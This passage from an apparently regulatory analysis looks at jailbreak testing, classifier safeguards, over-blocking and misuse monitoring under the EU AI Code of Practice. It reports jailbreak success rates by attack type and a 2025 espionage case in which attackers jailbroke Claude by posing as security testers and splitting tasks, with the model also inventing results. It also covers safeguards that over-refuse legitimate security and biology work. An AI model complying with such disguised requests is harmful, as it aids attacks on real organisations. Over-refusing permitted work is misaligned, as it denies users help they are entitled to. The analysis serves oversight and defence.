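A larger test relied less on any single judge. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the answer harmful. The strictest judge confirmed 20.0% of the answers it reviewed and the most lenient 66.5%.

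| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one request (part of the list only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Search and persuasive rewording combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

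Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, but attacks that adapted to refusals succeeded much more often, usually within the first one or two steps. A provider that tested only with a standard list of old disguises would therefore greatly overestimate its model's resistance to jailbreaks.

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall. One persuasive rewording worked on it 18 times as often as on Fable 5. Fable 5 did better partly because it replied less often, answering 56.1% of the attempts in the combined tests, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models did answer, the search succeeded at fairly similar rates against all three, from 9.74% to 12.07%. But even then, persuasive rewording succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 (9.50%) than against Fable 5 (0.69%). Refusing to answer does withhold the harmful material, but a provider can improve this kind of score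 simply by making its model refuse more, and the test did not measure the harm to innocent users.

The overall rates are a poor guide to compliance with Article 55, because many of the requests are unrelated to systemic risk. In cybersecurity, the category closest to one of the Code's four named risks, the combined rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 1.17% for Fable 5.1 and 0.28% for Fable 5. On this measure, Fable 5.1 is much safer than Opus 4.8, although it did worse overall. Fable 5.1's highest subcategory rate, 45.6%, was for psychological manipulation. The Code treats manipulation as a named systemic risk only when it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

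Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of the apparent decline in robustness from Fable 5 may be due to a better attacker. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the voting rule, because Opus 4.8 comes out worst if one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand at scale. The test did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower the attack success rates.

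A small manual check found the opposite of the problem with Claude Sonnet 4's refusals. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened like refusals or warnings, but most of these then gave the forbidden content. A judge therefore has to assess the content of the whole answer, because both its format and its opening can mislead.

The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, if real, also points to a weakness in the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a new version must score at most slightly higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the provider must not know of any difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. Neither condition expressly requires a new jailbreak test. A version that is easier to persuade might therefore escape outside evaluation because nobody has noticed the change.

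### Measuring resistance in hours and dollars

Some testers measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to get help with biological misuse from one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to get it from a model released six months later.

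This progress was uneven across types of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

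Those estimates of hours may already be out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique could reduce the need for expert labour.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of universal jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the July results, FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. In Grok's weakest area, the cost was $24.

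Estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak fits Appendix 3 well, because signatories have to match the abilities of likely attackers. By this measure, even the best results are modest. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest models at costs up to $14,000, but in its rules on model theft, the Code assumes that a non-state group might spend many times that amount, up to €1 million, on one operation.

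### What a pass can show a regulator

A good result shows only that one group of testers, with a given budget, did not get certain content out of one version of a model. Even if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

The British results also suggest that skilled testers with 20 business days will find a universal jailbreak in almost any model. A Model Report that lists none may therefore reflect weak testing rather than strong safeguards. The AI Office cannot treat every reported jailbreak as a breach of Article 55, because that would give providers an incentive to test badly.

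Test results are more useful for comparing models, provided the tasks, budgets and judges are the same. No such common basis exists yet, so the "standardised protocols" that Article 55 refers to are partly missing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare across models. MLCommons offers its "Resilience Gap", which measures how far a model's safety falls under attack, as an industry standard, but its benchmark is still a draft.

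Until they exist, each provider largely chooses its own test, and the AI Office has to evaluate the test as well as the score. It needs to know the attack budget, the scoring rule and the success rate for each systemic risk. It also has the right to request more transcripts, which would show whether the judge counted refusals as jailbreaks or missed harmful answers that began with an apology.

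## Blocking jailbreaks and how much protection is enough

Testing shows a provider how easily people can jailbreak its model, and Commitment 5 of the Code of Practice covers what the provider must do about it. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaking, but the Code doesn't specify how many jailbreaks can succeed before a safeguard is no longer sufficiently robust.

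### A standard that depends on the risk

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available at the time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A provider that only copies its competitors' filters may therefore not meet the standard.

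None of these definitions specifies a jailbreak success rate, because the robustness a model needs depends on the harm a jailbreak could cause. Suppose 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed against each of two chatbots. The first can discuss detective novels in detail but can't provide any dangerous information, while the second could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Jailbreaking the first creates no systemic risk, so it needs no classifiers to satisfy Measure 5.1. A 5% success rate would probably be far too high for the second.

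Under Measure 5.1, the protection a model needs also depends on how the provider releases it. Protection that is adequate for a few known security teams could be inadequate for millions of strangers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, with strict safeguards, and a small group of vetted organisations gets Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

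Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. This explanation goes in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk. For the four risks the Code names, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The Framework also describes in general terms which safeguards each tier requires.

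The safety margin in this assessment has to allow for people bypassing the safeguards, so a provider can't assume that a classifier will stop every attack in use, even if it stopped every attack in testing. The Code lets the provider choose the size of the margin, as long as it is "appropriate for the systemic risk".

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has assessed the risks as acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", and it must also add safeguards and reassess the risks. Because the measure covers use as well as release, it still applies after launch. If a universal jailbreak for biological weapons appeared on a public forum, the provider would have to reconsider whether it could keep offering the model. The words "as necessary"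 suggest that the provider could keep the model available if a quick repair or a narrower release made the risk acceptable again.

### Refusals, classifiers, fallback and vetting

The Code lets providers choose their safeguards, and its examples include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access limited to vetted users. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe such layers with the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research. Every layer has holes, but an attack that gets through one will probably be stopped by the next. This works only if the layers have different weaknesses, so a classifier adds little protection if the same rewording gets past both it and the model.

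Refusal training builds a layer of protection into the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it also refuses similar requests it has never seen. This adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but the same model must both help users and watch for misuse. When Anthropic tested a 2024 version of Claude with 10,000 advanced jailbreak prompts, the model blocked only 14% of them by itself.

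A classifier only has to spot forbidden content, and a provider can retrain it without changing the main model. Output classifiers have to work quickly because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and to cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Such a classifier would stop the comic sketch about the librarians mid-sentence, ideally before the sketch named the murderer.

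With fallback, a weaker model answers the requests that a classifier blocks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, that model was Opus 4.8. Innocent users still get a competent answer, while malicious users get only what the weaker model can provide, which may still be harmful. In Franco's tests, cybersecurity attacks succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. Fallback is therefore safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or has good enough safeguards of its own.

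Some requests can't be sorted by their wording. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, may type exactly what a criminal would. But a provider can check beforehand who the user is and who authorised the work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two programs for this, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Anthropic's 30-day data retention applies to these customers by default, but the company is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored with the customer. Some monitoring is still needed because a criminal who takes over a vetted account also gets its weaker safeguards.

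### The 2025 classifier experiment

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content their classifiers should allow or block. The list for chemical weapons allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to generate many example requests and answers from the list. They varied these by translating and paraphrasing them and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

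Anthropic tested a prototype jailbreak defence through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. Some participants did extract harmful information, but none got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

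The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper and more permissive version. Of the 10,000 prompts in the automated test, 86% worked on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant.

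In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case.

Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have fixed them. Both points are fair, but a real attacker might have much more than a week.

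The programmer Willison was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a technique that got answers to only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong. This argument is persuasive for long technical projects, but much less so for harms that need only one good answer, such as an attack on a single serious software flaw.

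### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads an answer together with the request. The Answer "the second one" looks harmless by itself, but it identifies a murderer if the user asked which of three suspects committed the murder.

The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the 2025 design, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system this is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the main model already produces internally while it writes. The probe costs next to nothing and covers all traffic. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two results:

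final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, which the Swiss cheese model depends on. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of bounty on four systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one technique could get a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

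| System | Attack attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

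The drop in cost is the clearest result. The gain in robustness is less certain. Finding one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which is worse than the measured rate for the 2025 design. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it appears. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

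Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-tier filter that OpenAI uses for biology. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges instead of a topic. FAR.AI's cost estimates are more useful for comparing results across companies than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own tests. They put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same group as Fable 5, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind.

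### The safety margin and four kinds of cyber request

Fable 5 needed broader protection than these experiments had tested, because it was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's earlier public models. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). In an outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

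Part of this resistance comes from the classifier safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which blocking starts. A lower threshold blocks more disguised attacks but also more innocent questions. A provider could use a wide classifier margin to justify a smaller safety margin in the risk assessment under Measure 4.1.

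After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cyber classifiers were meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
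| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some false alarms occur |

Anthropic considers nearly all security work to be "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders, so it sorts requests by how much each side gains. It blocks some activities that defenders regularly practise, such as evading detection software, because attackers gain far more from them.

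Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to allow it to find the rest, since defenders have to know about a flaw to fix it. This fits the Code's focus on risk, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it unlocks something attackers can get elsewhere. But it also means that if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Anthropic could cite that as a reason to relax its own.

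For some requests outside cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic initially used safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced two days after the launch, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made them visible. Under the Code, a signatory may be able to hide a safeguard from users, but it must describe all its safety mitigations to the AI Office in the Model Report.

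### What over-blocking costs

Anthropic's launch figures show that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, which suggests little disruption overall. But an average over all users doesn't show which users are interrupted most. A biologist could encounter the classifiers in nearly every session, while someone planning a holiday might never notice them.

Security professionals complained immediately. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic's own categories list secure coding as benign. The classifier Anthropic added before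 the model returned in July flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

Biology was worse, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

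Benchmarks roughly measure the loss. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When the testers counted refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The drop exaggerates the loss to ordinary users, who would have received an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

On a test called Agents' Last Exam, safeguards diverted some tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the five-point gap is only an approximate measure of how much diversion lowers the pass rate.

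Anthropic has since narrowed its filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice, spelled out the harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped healthcare professionals and people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

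This restriction is difficult to apply because useful medical research can also involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that the alternative to broad filters was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this decrease came from a policy change rather than a more accurate classifier, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. The remaining safeguards still measurably reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with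 looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

Vetted access should help the professionals whom the filters block, but it has grown slowly. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to its Opus models for now, while the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. A small European laboratory could therefore wait much longer than a large American one for the strongest model.

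The Code puts little pressure on providers to avoid blocking innocent requests, and Measure 5.1 sets no limit on how many a safeguard may block. One recital recognises methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities" as advances in the state of the art, and acknowledges that such precision takes more work. But a signatory would still find it easier to prove that its safeguards were robust if it refused every biology question. Most of the pressure to narrow safeguards comes from customers, who can switch to another company's model.

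### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

Measure 5.1 is arguably circular, because safeguards are appropriate if they make the risk acceptable, and each provider writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Best practice is also whatever providers accept as best practice. The tiers in Measure 4.1 must be measurable, but they mainly measure what a model can do and need not measure how well its safeguards resist attack. The Code requires providers to name the attackers their defences against theft should stop, but has no such requirement for jailbreak defences. A provider can therefore call its classifiers robust without stating how much attacker skill, time or money they should withstand.

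The AI Office can still enforce some requirements. A signatory must explain in its Model Report how its safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1, keep a record of its key decisions, and be ready to justify any practice it relies on as best or state of the art. If it commits in its Framework to output filters for a certain tier and then releases a model in that tier without them, the AI Office can enforce that commitment.

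Officials can also compare providers. A provider whose model was as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's tests would struggle to argue that its safeguards were at the forefront of the technology. Providers have less reason to cite expense now that Cunningham and colleagues have cut the computation their classifiers need by more than 95%.

Comparing providers works less well for those in the middle. If one company's classifiers withstand ten hours of expert attack and another's withstand thirty, nothing in the Code determines whether ten hours is enough. The AI Office would have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable, using estimates that mostly come from the provider.

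### Would a fixed number work better?

If the law allowed no more than 5% of jailbreak attempts to succeed, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have met that limit, since 4.4% of attempts got past them, even though a member of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week. The rule would also treat the detective chatbot and the biology chatbot alike.

A provider could also meet the target without making its model much safer. It could test with old disguises, which hardly ever worked in Franco's experiment, and leave out the adaptive attacks that did work. Or it could make the model refuse more requests of every kind. A regulator could prevent some of this by prescribing a set of attacks, but providers would then train their classifiers on that set while attackers moved on to other methods.

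Requirements stated in hours of effort would also go out of date, because automated techniques like the UK AI Security Institute's could replace some of the expert labour.

These objections apply more to a number written into law than to one that a provider chooses for a particular risk and publishes before testing. A Framework could specify, for example, that experts using the best automated tools of the day should find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 1,500 hours of attacks. Measure 4.1 allows this kind of criterion but doesn't require it. Signatories have to reassess their Frameworks at least once a year, so they could raise the figure as attacks improved. Some would choose an easy target, but the AI Office could see that by comparing their Frameworks.

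Such a target would also have to account for how quickly the provider reacts. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 is to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A classifier that takes 30 hours to defeat may be enough if the provider notices the attack on the first day, but not if the provider takes a month to notice.

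## Detecting jailbreaks in use

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, but lets them choose most of the methods and sets no deadline for detecting a jailbreak.

### What Measure 3.5 requires

A signatory must conduct "appropriate" post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about what a released model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The signatory uses this information to decide whether the model's systemic risk is still acceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update.

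A signatory that builds products on its own model must monitor the model inside those products. Anthropic, for instance, must monitor its model in its Claude chat service. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the model.

The other methods are only examples. Samwald and colleagues list 11, and a signatory must take the list into account but doesn't have to use everything on it. Several of the methods could reveal jailbreaks:

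- privacy-preserving logs of the model's inputs and outputs
- bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels
- searches of public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use
- records of users breaking the model's use restrictions, and of any incidents that followed
- monitoring of hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer

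A signatory that keeps no logs doesn't automatically breach Measure 3.5. But if its case for releasing a model depends on classifiers that block dangerous information, it would struggle to justify calling its monitoring appropriate unless it can tell whether people bypass the classifiers. Logs cover only the copies of a model that the provider hosts, not those that people download and run themselves.

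The measure is about the risk from a model, not about individual users, so it doesn't require signatories to investigate or close suspicious accounts. Those steps fit better under Measure 5.1, which lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation. Measure 9.1 covers the search for serious incidents.

### From a flag to a ban

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, described one provider's detection process to the US Congress in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

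1. An automated system flags an exchange. Anthropic uses classifiers trained on cyberattacks, as well as YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious software.
2. The provider groups flagged exchanges by account, and links accounts that behave alike or share technical traces.
3. People investigate the group and decide whether it is misuse.
4. The provider bans the accounts and adjusts its classifiers to catch similar behaviour.
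5. It warns the victims, contacts the authorities and shares indicators of compromise with other companies. These are traces, such as network addresses or malicious files, by which others can recognise the same attacker.

The human review in the middle is slow and expensive, and providers can't easily remove it, because most flags are false.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

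| | Requests per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 50,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | about 50,100 |

The share of flags that are correct is:

99 ÷ 50,100 ≈ 0.2%

The classifier catches almost every harmful request, but only about one in 500 of its flags is correct. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's cheapest 2026 classifier system refused, would raise the share of correct flags to only 1.9%.

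A provider can still use such a classifier to block requests automatically. A wrongly blocked user loses one answer, or gets it from a weaker model, and can keep using the service. Automatic bans would be much worse, because they could shut out tens of thousands of innocent customers every day. Automatic reports to the police would include about 500 false cases for every real one. Having people check every flag is also impractical, because at two minutes each, 50,100 flags a day would take 1,670 hours, the daily work of more than 200 full-time reviewers.

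A second automated check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A check with the same accuracy would then leave 98 correct flags and about 250 false ones, so 28% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, checks tend to share some mistakes. For example, both are likely to flag a penetration tester's legitimate request.

Grouping flags by account helps for a similar reason. A customer who sends 200 harmless requests a day gets one false flag on average, while a customer with 20 harmful requests among 200 gets about 21. The provider can then start with the accounts that have the most flags. This works badly for security professionals, whose ordinary work repeatedly sets off the classifier. It also fails against attackers who split their work across many accounts, or into pieces that don't look harmful enough to flag.

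### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Attackers did both in a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group broke into a handful of them.

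The attackers jailbroke Claude by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and claiming to be testing defences. They had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks, so Claude never received the whole plan. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding weaknesses, writing the code to exploit them and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value.

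The group used many accounts and hid its location behind a private network, but its sustained pattern of activity exposed it. One of Anthropic's automated systems alerted human investigators within two weeks of the first attack activity the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, the investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude itself to analyse the data. Anthropic also improved its cyber classifiers and began working on ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

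In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to empty a database. Detection after two weeks can end such a campaign and limit the number of victims, but it comes too late for the earliest ones.

At the congressional hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should trigger an instant flag. A provider could add such a flag, but defenders make this request all the time, so the flag would rarely point to an attacker. The provider would still need the grouping and the human review, which are the slow parts.

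Security researchers criticised Anthropic's evidence. Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, so other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's threat intelligence lead, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing doesn't help organisations that have no such agreement.

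Other critics doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. Klein acknowledged that building the attack software was the hardest part and that people did it. Claude also invented some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic first reported the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

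These objections weaken the claim that the attack was nearly autonomous. They matter less for the finding that somebody jailbroke Claude, used it against real targets and lost the accounts. But the evidence about detection comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company can verify the two-week figure, and Anthropic can't know how many similar campaigns it missed.

### Threat reports from 2026

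Providers' own reports remain the main public source on detected misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched attacks that Anthropic had investigated to a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. The analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tooling, such as writing malware. A low number of bans could mean that such misuse is rare, that detection is poor, or both.

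Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. Because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, they can't show how common any kind of misuse is, but they illustrate some of the difficulties a monitoring team faces.

Providers can no longer infer much about who an attacker is from the attacker's apparent skill. A group in China that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. In the 2025 espionage campaign, AI agents did most of the work under light supervision. Anthropic found that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

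Stolen API keys are a more direct problem for detection. Companies that build on Claude identify themselves with an API key, a secret code that works like a password, and criminals steal and trade these keys. A provider that groups requests by account will attribute the attack to the victim of the theft. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing hostile requests with those of the keys' owners. Closing such an account punishes an innocent company, and the attacker moves to another key. The provider has to detect that the key is being used differently.

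Attacks also still take much less time than the two weeks that detection took in 2025. One intruder went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.

The only misuse involving models of the Fable or Mythos class was one case of distillation. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards and may be right, but the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three of the months covered, and the report wouldn't include a jailbreak that no system flagged. Anthropic has answered one criticism by publishing indicators of compromise for several of the groups in the 2026 report.

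### Privacy law and missing logs

Reviewing logs means reading what people wrote to a chatbot, often about their health, work or politics. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a provider to have a legal ground for the review, collect only the personal data it needs, and keep the data only as long as it needs them. Preventing serious misuse can qualify as a legitimate interest, but the provider has to weigh it against the interests of its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that someone depends on for work might be such a decision, which is another reason to have a person confirm each ban.

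The Code doesn't override these rules. Samwald and colleagues say that other EU laws complement its safety chapter, and their example of logging is explicitly "privacy-preserving". They don't say how long a signatory should keep its logs. According to a recital, information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of it. That is a reason to keep logs longer, although the GDPR favours shorter retention.

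The espionage case gives a rough idea of how long providers need to keep logs for an investigation. Detection took up to two weeks and the investigation another ten days, so the oldest relevant records could have been 24 days old by the end. The 30-day retention that Anthropic requires for Fable 5 would just have covered that period. A provider that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the records from the start of the campaign.

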